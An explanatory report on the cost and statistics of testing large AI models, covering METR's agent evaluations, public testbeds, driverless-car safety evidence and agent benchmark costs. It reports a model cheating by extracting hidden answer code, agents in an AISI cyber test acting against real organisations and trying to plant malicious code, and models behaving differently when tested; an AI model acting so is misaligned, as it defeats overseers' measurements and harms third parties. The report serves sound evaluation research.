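# Testing large AI models at scale: the limits of public testbeds and the infrastructure that would be needed

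## What testing a large AI model takes

AI evaluation is the structured testing of an AI model or system to find out what it can do, what it tends to do, and what a determined user can make it do. Companies evaluate their own models during development and before release, and nonprofits, universities and government institutes evaluate them too. Some governments also run testbeds, which are physical or virtual facilities where people try out AI systems under controlled or realistic conditions. A recent example is the AI Technology Evaluation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which developers join voluntarily. The programme supplies blind data for their models to work on, beginning with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to Defense One (2026). Governments also run regulatory sandboxes, in which a company develops or tries a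 system for a limited time under a regulator's supervision.

Large models are general-purpose AI models at or near the leading edge that are costly to train and run. A common argument is that public testbeds are too small to assess them. "Scale" in that argument can refer to the size of the model, meaning how much computation went into training it and how much hardware it needs to run. It can also refer to the size of the test, which depends on how many tasks the tester sets, how many attempts the model gets at each, and how long an attempt may last. The two can vary separately, since a tester can give a very large model a short quiz over the internet at little cost, or run a small model through a hundred thousand attempts. The argument is mostly about large tests, but model size still matters because it raises the cost of each attempt and makes the model harder to run without its developer's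 help.

### One test, from question to report

The simplest evaluation is a list of questions with an answer key, but much current testing is of agents. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. The software around the model that lets it do this is called a scaffold. METR, a research nonprofit, tests agents built on leading models and describes its procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR measures an agent's "time horizon", which is the length of task, counted in the time a human expert needs, at which the agent should succeed half the time. To find it, METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve of success against human task length and takes the point where the curve crosses 50%.

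*Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to decide why they are testing, then define the ability they want to measure, then check that the test measures it. Specialists call this last property construct validity. How evaluators define the ability also limits what they can claim from the results. For example, METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so an eight-hour time horizon does not mean that a model can do a day's work in every profession.

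**The tasks.** When METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, it added 73, removed 15 and revised 53. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the removals and revisions mostly dealt with confusing instructions, faulty scoring, or tasks that an agent could pass by a trick. Testers also have to establish how hard each task is. METR does this by paying skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and timing them, which becomes difficult when a task takes a day or more. Only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer have measured human times, and the rest have estimates.

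**Access.** Testers may have black-box access, where they see only a model's inputs and outputs, white-box access, where they can also examine its internal workings, or something in between. To evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) had access to the final version, a "railfree" version (presumably one with fewer safeguards) and the model's raw written reasoning, all through an interface to OpenAI's computers. Testers don't need permission to use an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, but METR must then find a hosting company that runs the model correctly and keeps no copy of METR's private tasks.

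**The scaffold and the environment.** METR first tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks, picks a scaffold that suits it and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. The final score has to come from other tasks. In the International Network's experience, tuning the set-up on the same tasks that produce the reported result is one of the most common and consequential mistakes. The agent also needs a computer to work on, usually a sealed one called a sandbox, and each attempt should begin from a clean copy. Anthropic reports in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that in some internal tests its Claude model gained an unfair advantage from records left behind by earlier attempts.

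Making a test realistic also takes work. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) reverse-engineered Anthropic's coding tool to simulate its use inside the company. A second model simulated the human users and the tools' replies. Without enough guidance, it produced replies that looked obviously fake.

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. METR launches six runs per task, about 1,000 in all, and limits the time and tokens each run can use. Tokens are the units of text a model reads and writes, each about three-quarters of an English word. The runs could in theory finish in a day, but machines fail and tasks turn out to need repair, so the whole evaluation takes at least one to two weeks.

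Testers need to run each task several times because the same model can pass it once and fail it the next time. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³). The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network in three of ten attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. A single attempt would most likely have failed, making the model appear incapable of the attack.

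A program can check whether code works, but for open-ended answers testers use another model as the grader, or human experts, who are slower and more expensive. Bad grading can affect a score more than anything else. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench. The grader had rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", and some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce. After Anthropic fixed these faults and made the scaffold less restrictive, the model scored 95%. Testers find such faults by reading the transcripts, the full records of what the agent did.

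The transcripts of GPT-5.6 Sol contained a good deal of cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. If METR counts runs with cheating as failures, as it usually does, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If it counts them as successes, the estimate exceeds 270 hours. If it excludes them, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

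METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report before publication. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information and that the public should not treat the exercise as formal oversight.

### Five parts of evaluation capacity

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation infrastructure as everything material and institutional that a test depends on, including the funding and agreements that keep that infrastructure available. In practice, a testbed mainly needs compute, access, staff, tasks and secure environments, and a shortage of each harms testing in a different way.

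A tester short of compute has to cut the number of tasks, the number of attempts or the token limit. Cutting the token limit is the hardest to notice, because an agent that runs out of tokens looks just like one that cannot do the task. METR therefore checks after its runs whether the model had enough tokens.

Poor access creates a similar confusion, because a tester may not be able to tell whether a model is refusing or incapable when the developer's safeguards are on. Adan and colleagues argue that black-box access also rules out rigorous tests of many safety properties. They describe a joint government exercise in 2025 for which Kenyan researchers built tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and no document shows Kenya running a model. Kenya's contribution of people and tasks does not establish that it could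 have repeated the test alone.

Staff shortages leave some models unmeasured. METR says limited capacity makes it skip some releases, and its results page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a measurement. A tester with too few people to read transcripts may also publish a wrong number, like the 42% above, without noticing the error.

Tasks wear out. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, give a simple formula for how well one test item separates strong models from weaker ones:

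d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the item's difficulty, c is the ability of the best models, and z, between 0 and 1, is how far the item has leaked into training data or otherwise become predictable. The function φ peaks at zero, so an item is most informative when its difficulty matches the ability of the best models. As c rises, old items become less informative, and only scarce experts can write replacements. Esposito and Zhang conclude that replacement costs rise at an increasing rate and that private test-makers will invest too little because they capture only part of the social benefit. Their model assumes the accelerating costs rather than establishing them, but the decline in old items' usefulness is easy to observe. For example, METR warns that its current tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours.

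Without a secure environment, the test itself can do harm. In July 2026 AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models, with the agents on the open internet and the developers' misuse filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* states that in ten runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. AISI had no system built to monitor the evaluation as it ran, and general security monitoring caught the activity instead. Because containment was weak, AISI then had to stop all related evaluations and disable internal access to its most capable models.

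Software may be the easiest of these things to share. METR's *June 2026 progress report* announces the open-source release of Hawk, its platform for running very large numbers of evaluations. At least one government unit is to use the platform, but it does not come with model access, experts or a budget for tokens.

### The argument from scale

Convergence Analysis, a research group, made an early version of the argument in 2024. It wrote that advanced models were too flexible for ordinary risk assessment and that regulatory agencies lacked the staff, money and expertise to develop thorough evaluations on their own.

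1. General-purpose models have too many uses for a few tests to cover.
2. Rare failures matter when a very large number of people use a model.
3. Harder tasks need longer runs.
4. Model behaviour varies, so testers must repeat each task.
5. Developers release new versions often, and each version needs testing again.
6. Public testbeds lack the means to do all this.
7. Governments therefore need to build new testing infrastructure.

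The first six are wholly or partly empirical. The seventh is a recommendation, and beyond the first six it depends on a judgement that the public should have this assurance from public testers and that there is no cheaper way to provide it.

A few tests can cover many uses only if results in one field reliably predict results in another. METR has found similar rates of progress across fields but very different absolute levels, and it expects time horizons on economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. This supports the argument that many tests are needed. A small set of tests that reliably predicted behaviour elsewhere would be evidence against it.

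It is unclear how often rare failures occur and how bad they are. Incident reports and records of real use can provide evidence on both questions. In the AISI incident, GPT-5.6 Sol went out of bounds in one of its 35 runs. If that were the true rate, a tester making six runs would have had about a 16% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

The claim about longer runs is the easiest to check. Testers can raise the token limit and see whether the success rate keeps rising or levels off.

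METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating a test is informative mainly for the tasks with mixed results, so a tester who could identify them early would need fewer runs in total.

Retesting is worthwhile if new versions behave differently. In AISI's tests, a later version of Mythos Preview completed the same simulated network in six of ten attempts, up from three. With so few attempts, the difference could be luck. The later version also completed a second simulated network in three of ten attempts, which is harder to explain by chance because no model had solved that network before.

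The claim about public testbeds concerns particular institutions, so readers can check it for each one against its budget, staff numbers and access agreements.

One of three objections to the argument as a whole is that well-targeted tests are more useful than numerous ones. Anthropic advises teams that 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures are a great start, although this advice is for early product development, where each change has large effects. Better statistics can also help. In a study of 22 models on three benchmarks, NIST researchers showed that a more explicit statistical model measures uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods.

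Another objection is that a public tester can borrow the resources it lacks. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it model access and tokens. Critics of such arrangements reply that the provider can withdraw these resources. Adan and colleagues also found that evaluators who designed their own tests but ran them on infrastructure controlled by others had at most partial independence.

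The last objection is that running an invalid test more times does not make it valid. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol came from a decision about how to score cheating, and running the same tasks another thousand times would not have settled how to score it. Models may also behave differently when something in a task suggests that it is a test. The International Network treats this as a threat to validity, and repetition alone would not remove it.

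## Driverless cars: how many trials a safety claim needs

A tester who makes six runs will probably miss a failure that occurs once in 35 runs. Safety claims usually concern much rarer failures, and statisticians have a standard way to calculate how many trials such a claim needs. The best-known use of this calculation in AI is for driverless cars, which have now driven enough miles that it can be compared with experience.

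### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails with probability p in each trial, and that the trials are independent, so one result has no bearing on the next. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. If p were large, a clean record would be very unlikely. By convention, testers draw the line at a 5% chance, and the largest p that a clean record leaves open is the solution of

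(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) traces to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The result is a ceiling on the failure rate, not an estimate of it, because a system with no faults would get the same ceiling from the same number of trials. Short tests leave the ceiling high. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that acts in the physical world, puts it at 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50.

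| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | about 474,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | about 30 million | about 47 million |

A single failure raises the number of trials needed by more than half. The figures also assume that the trials are independent and come from the conditions in which the system will operate, according to *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems.

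### RAND's 275 million miles

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. Crashes on American roads killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate was no higher. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

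Real driverless cars will have some fatal crashes, so Kalra and Paddock also worked out two harder cases. In one, the tester wants to know the failure rate to within 20%. In the other, the cars are 20% safer than human drivers and the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', no failures seen | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
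| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Driving the 11 billion miles would take the same 100 cars about 500 years. Google's test fleet, which later became Waymo's, had 55 cars at the time and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety in terms of deaths and injuries before the cars went on sale. They recommended simulation, tests of chosen scenarios and pilot studies, along with rules that regulators would revise as evidence came in.

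The method was not new. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a mailing-list discussion of the RAND work, Peter Ladkin mentions that some of the list's members had been dealing with such calculations for decades. Lorenzo Strigini also defends the conclusion there and explains that it assumes neither the system nor the way people use it changes while the miles accumulate. New software or a new type of road violates that assumption.

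### Waymo's record

Waymo, the driverless taxi company backed by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is almost exactly RAND's first figure, but Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes.

The evidence is much stronger for injuries. Waymo's cars were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against a human benchmark of 3.77, a reduction of 82%. The reduction was 95% for crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, or about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. RAND's figure of 11 billion miles was for cars only 20% better than human drivers, and a bigger difference takes fewer miles to detect.

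Waymo's own researchers made the comparison, using the crash reports that the company must file with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. For human drivers, they use police crash records and mileage estimates from the counties where Waymo operates, limited to passenger vehicles on the same types of road. They give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, because human crash rates differ between neighbourhoods. They also raise the human injury crash figure, because NHTSA estimates that police never hear of 32% of injury crashes. For both Waymo and human drivers, they count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. An average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with human crashes would make Waymo's relative crash rate look nearly twice as high as it is.

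The correction for unreported crashes is the easiest of these choices to dispute, but without it the human rate would fall to about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes in which an airbag deployed, and those show a reduction of 82%. The company has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals and lets anyone download the data.

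An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). The exception was Austin, where Waymo's cars had a higher crash rate than human drivers. Waymo's own figures for Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes, but both findings can be right because Waymo's figures cover a later period and exclude crashes without injuries.

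Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where it says it has driven too little. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three cars had entered a construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents involved no collisions or injuries. It then suspended freeway driving in all five areas where its cars had been allowed on freeways (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Safety problems had already halted its freeway rides in California once that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

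None of this contradicts the 82% figure. A car that drives into a work zone without hitting anything doesn't add to a count of injury crashes, and a record from city streets can't be applied to freeways without further evidence. Waymo's cars had been driving on California's freeways for years before it offered the public rides there in November 2025, so the problem wasn't a complete lack of testing.

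### Evidence from ordinary service

Waymo could gather this much evidence because passengers were using the cars. In an update on its safety data, Waymo says it drives more than four million miles a week. At that rate, it takes less than six weeks to cover the roughly 22 million miles that RAND's imaginary fleet would drive in a year. By contrast, all the companies with California permits together logged just over nine million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Waymo alone drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, more than half of them with passengers.

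California requires far fewer test miles than RAND's figure before it lets a company carry the public. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets a minimum of 50,000 test miles per phase for a light vehicle. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without an injury crash would still be consistent with a rate as high as 60 per million miles, about 16 times Waymo's human benchmark. The DMV therefore also requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe. Once the cars are in service, it can limit the fleet's size and the places, speeds and weather in which it operates. Under the earlier rules, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit.

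Deployment can stand in for prior testing under these conditions because failures are visible and each one does limited harm. When a Pony.AI test car hit a road divider and a sign in 2021, the federal regulator traced the crash to a rare combination of rounding errors in the software, a fault few testers would have thought to look for. The company corrected the code and recalled three vehicles.

The drawback is that the public bears the risk while the evidence accumulates. That may be acceptable for a car that has already passed other tests and enters service a few neighbourhoods at a time. It is much harder to justify when a failure could kill thousands of people at once, because the first failure observed would be the disaster the test was supposed to prevent. Language model failures are also less visible than car crashes. Someone who gets help with a fraud from a chatbot has no reason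 to report it, so a company can have records of billions of conversations and still not know how often its model fails.

### From miles to prompts

Language models are easier to test than cars in one respect. A model can answer a short prompt in seconds without putting bystanders at risk, so 300,000 trials are feasible, although the cost rises steeply for agents that work for hours. Even if all of the roughly 1,000 runs in a METR evaluation were independent and free of some unwanted behaviour, they would only establish that the behaviour's rate is below about 0.3%.

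Public safety tests for language models are often too small to rule out rare failures. Kaur examined eight widely used sets of test prompts, the largest of which has 2,100. If a model gave no harmful answers to those 2,100 prompts, that would put its harm rate below about 1 in 700. Such tests are useful for common failures, and seven of the eight sets are large enough to rule out a rate of 1 in 100. But people query language models billions of times a day, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026). At one billion queries a day, a failure rate of 1 in 10 million would mean about 100 failures daily.

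Test prompts are neither independent nor typical of real use, though these figures treat them as both. Test writers produce many prompts from the same template, and a model that refuses one version tends to refuse the others. If each template yields m prompts and ρ is the correlation between their results, the effective number of independent prompts is roughly the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones.

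Kaur also compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On a standard measure of similarity in wording, the two sets scored 0.18 against each other and 0.057 against the real queries. The low score may not be a fault, since the sets are meant to resemble attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. But without evidence linking the test prompts to real ones, a test that finds no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use.

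Asking each question once can also miss harmful answers that a model gives only some of the time. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models, first taking the most predictable answer and then sampling 10,000 answers per request. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully in the first test and 74% harmfully at least once in the second. Harmless-looking changes in wording could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

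Attackers make use of both effects. A person who wants forbidden information can rephrase a question until something works, whereas traffic doesn't adapt to find a car's weak point. The failure rate then depends on the attacker's skill as well as the model, so no fixed p describes it. Attacks also make trials harder to count. If an expert makes a hundred attempts, each based on the last, Kaur counts them as one trial.

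Waymo adds together miles driven under many software releases. It defends this partly by pointing out that recent miles make up most of the total, and it assesses each new release separately before putting it on the road. Read strictly, Strigini's assumption would require the count to restart with every release. Language model testers who want to keep old results would have to show that the new version behaves like the old one, and some of AISI's results for successive versions of Mythos Preview suggest that it may not.

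### Getting by with fewer trials

Ordinary statistical refinements help a little. *Physical AI* describes a method for comparing robots that lets the tester stop as soon as the answer is clear, which saves up to 32% of the trials. A tester who can run only a thousandth of the trials required needs a different approach.

Simulation lets testers skip the uneventful miles. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put their software in the place of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Testers learn far more from each of these trials than from an ordinary mile, because such situations are extremely rare on the road. The method covers only situations that someone has thought to include, and the simulation has to be accurate. Accuracy is a known difficulty when simulation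 is used to test language models. In the AISI case study, the simulated users' replies sometimes looked obviously fake.

**Deliberate search** means trying to make the system fail. Suppose a team of attackers succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails against a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 harmless answers, with no harmful ones, to provide as much evidence when the question is whether the harm rate is 1 in 1,000 or half that. This is the best argument against just demanding larger tests. But the tester has to know both success rates. The rate for unsafe models has to be measured by trying the same attack on a model known to have the flaw, and Kaur finds that almost no laboratory reports it. A search can also find failures so contrived that no user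 would encounter them.

**Extrapolation** uses near misses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by researchers at Anthropic, start from the fact that a prompt the model usually refuses still has some small probability of producing the unwanted answer. They measure that probability for each prompt in a small test and ask how high it would be for the worst prompt in a much larger set. The steps are:

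1. Estimate the probability p for each test prompt, either by sampling many answers or from the probabilities that the model assigns to its own words.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of prompts that score at least ψ.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n to find the score expected for the worst of n prompts, and convert it back to a probability.

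Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁴ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, and the method assumes that it shrinks by a quarter again with each further tenfold increase in prompts. It would therefore forecast a probability of about 0.6% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and about 2% for the worst in 100,000. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods.

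Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and too low, which is the dangerous direction, 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. In a smaller experiment closer to real use, where the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude.

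A tester could use such forecasts to decide where to test more, but they are too uncertain to certify a model. Jones and colleagues never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond their sample, and going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones would require six. They also assumed that future prompts would resemble the test prompts and that attackers would not adapt.

Later work has reduced the number of samples needed for the first step. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity so that it produces harmful answers more often, sample from the altered version, and then correct for the change. An answer that is 1,000 times more likely in the altered model counts for one-thousandth as much. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. *Estimating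 Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) aims to estimate probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion by splitting a rare event into a chain of less rare steps and multiplying their probabilities. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes the model itself so that a small sample better predicts its worst behaviour.

Angell and colleagues' technique needs fewer samples, but it requires control over a model's internal activity and access to the exact probabilities of its outputs. Anyone can have both with an open-weight model, while a public tester would need the developer's cooperation to use the technique on a closed one.

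## The Holistic Agent Leaderboard: what testing AI agents costs

Passengers help pay for Waymo's miles, but someone who tests AI agents has to pay for every run. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project led from Princeton University, is one of the fullest public records of what these runs cost. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes 21,730 agent runs that cost about $40,000 in total.

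### Nine benchmarks and nine models

The team wanted comparable results. Before HAL, testers had tried four or more of its nine models with the same scaffold on only two of its nine benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. The benchmarks cover web browsing, programming, scientific research and customer service. In GAIA, for example, an agent answers questions that need web searches and several steps of reasoning. The models ranged from OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 to cheaper ones such as Gemini 2.0 Flash. Most scaffolds came from earlier work on each benchmark, and the team added a generalist scaffold that works on several benchmarks.

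HAL's software starts hundreds of virtual machines, gives each one an agent and a task, records every call to the model and its price, and scores the result. Because the tasks run in parallel, a benchmark that could take weeks takes hours. Charitable funders and Princeton paid for the project, and OpenAI and Google gave free credits for their own models. Like METR, HAL therefore gets some of its resources from companies whose models it tests.

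### What sets the price

AI companies charge by the token. At the time of the tests, Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written, while Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 and $0.40. The number of tokens depends on the scaffold, which controls how much text the model sees at each step and how many steps it can take. The cost of a test is therefore specific to a model, scaffold and token budget.

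The choice of scaffold alone can change the cost of a test twentyfold. Princeton University's *o3 Medium (April 2025)*, a results page for one OpenAI model, lists a GAIA score of 32.7% for $136. With the generalist scaffold, the same model scored 28.5% for $2,828, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a survey of evaluation costs. Sometimes the more expensive scaffold does score higher. Princeton University's *Claude Opus 4 (May 2025)* lists GAIA scores for that model of 30.3% for $273 with one scaffold and 57.6% for $1,686 with another.

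The table shows the cost of a full pass, meaning one agent's attempt at every task in a benchmark. The medians come from *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) and the ranges from Hugging Face.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Median cost of a pass | Cheapest and dearest pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | $22 | $0.31 to $180 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research) | 45 | $66 | $2 to $510 |
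| SciCode (scientific programming) | 65 | $67 | $0.12 to $625 |
| GAIA (research questions) | 165 | $140 | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (fixing software) | 50 | $163 | $4 to $1,600 |
| Online Mind2Web (using websites) | 300 | $276 | $5 to $1,610 |

Within each benchmark, the most expensive pass cost at least 250 times as much as the cheapest. The $2,829 pass through GAIA, almost certainly the o3 one above, cost about $17 a question. The team didn't test Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because it estimated that this would cost about $20,000, half as much as everything else combined.

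Later models have often given better results for the money. Princeton University's live *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* site now covers 26,597 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the top score in the site's GAIA table, 74.5%, and cost $178 to test, while the older Claude Opus 4.1 scored 68.5% and cost $562. On CORE-Bench Hard, Claude Opus 4.5 with Anthropic's own coding scaffold scored far higher than Opus 4.1 with the older scaffold, and cost $87 rather than $412. These are all 2025 models because Princeton has paused adding new ones while it studies reliability.

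But harder tests cost more. In PaperBench, an agent has to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and Hugging Face puts the cost of testing one agent at about $9,500, including grading.

### One attempt and eight

Kapoor and colleagues could afford only one run per task for most of their evaluations. Princeton University's *GAIA Benchmark* reports that Claude Opus 4 scored 64.85% for $666 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 64.24% for $122, both with high reasoning effort. The scores differ by one question out of 165, so a second run could easily reverse their order.

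A single run can also make an agent look more dependable than it is. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, tested customer service agents, with a language model playing the customer. They estimated the chance that an agent would succeed in all of k attempts at the same task. If it has succeeded in c of n attempts, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k attempts from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n:

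C(c, k) / C(n, k)

An agent that succeeds in six of eight attempts has a success rate of 75%, but its estimated chance of succeeding twice in a row is 15/28, or 54%. Averaged over the benchmark's retail tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o had a success rate of about 61% on a single attempt and about 25% when all eight attempts had to succeed.

If GPT-4o had had a 61% chance of succeeding on every task, it would have succeeded eight times in a row only about 2% of the time. The actual figure was 25%, which means that it completed some tasks almost every time and others hardly ever. METR saw the same pattern in GPT-5.

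GPT-4o is an old model, but recent gains in capability have brought only small improvements in reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found this by testing 15 models on two benchmarks. Its measures of reliability include consistency and tolerance of reworded instructions. One measure of consistency takes the success rate p on each task and averages (2p − 1)² over all tasks. A task that the agent always or never solves counts as 1, and a task that it solves half the time counts as 0, so an agent that always fails every task gets a perfect score.

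Hugging Face calculates that running everything in HAL eight times would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. This would make the accuracy figures much more trustworthy but would do little to support a safety claim. If an agent succeeds at a task eight times in a row, its failure rate on that task could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence.

### The price of ruling out a rare failure

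Dividing $40,000 by 21,730 runs gives an average of $1.84 a run. By the rule of three, a tester who wants to show that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 runs needs 2,995 runs without a failure. The table shows the cost of that test, and of a test for a failure rate below 1 in a million, at HAL's average price per run and at the lowest and highest average prices per task on SWE-bench Verified Mini.

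| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed | At $1.84 a run | At $0.08 a run | At $32 a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | $5,500 | $240 | $96,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | $5.5 million | $240,000 | $96 million |

The $0.08 was for DeepSeek R1 and the $32 for Claude Opus 4.1 with high reasoning effort. The $32 is probably an overestimate, because the scaffold reused stored text at a discount that HAL's accounts ignore. Prices also change quickly, and the price of o3 fell by 80% after its release. However, the $1.84 average includes many short tasks and cheap models, while tests for dangerous abilities often need long runs by the most expensive models. Testers must also pay for staff and mistakes. The HAL team spent $1,000 on one set of customer service tests before discovering that the scaffold, which came from the benchmark's official code, contained examples from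 the test.

Even with enough money for the cheaper test, testers can run into a provider's spending cap. Anthropic's default cap was $5,000 a month at its highest tier, and the team needed special approval for larger evaluations.

Most governments could pay for the first row of the table many times over. The second row would be harder to justify, because the tests would answer only one question about one agent under one set of conditions, and might have to be repeated for a new version of the model.

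### Why agent benchmarks are hard to shrink

Researchers have reduced such costs for question-and-answer models by asking fewer questions. HELM, a large collection of language tests from Stanford University, cost roughly $100,000 to run on 30 models. Later researchers cut its computation by a factor of 100 to 200 and still got nearly the same ranking, according to Hugging Face. Another team used 100 questions from a 14,000-question test to estimate scores on the full test, with an error of about 2%. This works because many questions are redundant. If the same models get the same questions right, asking all of those questions adds little information.

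Agent benchmarks have fewer tasks to cut, since they usually start with dozens or hundreds instead of thousands, and every remaining task still takes a long run. A reduced set also has to work for scaffolds that nobody had tried when the tester chose the tasks.

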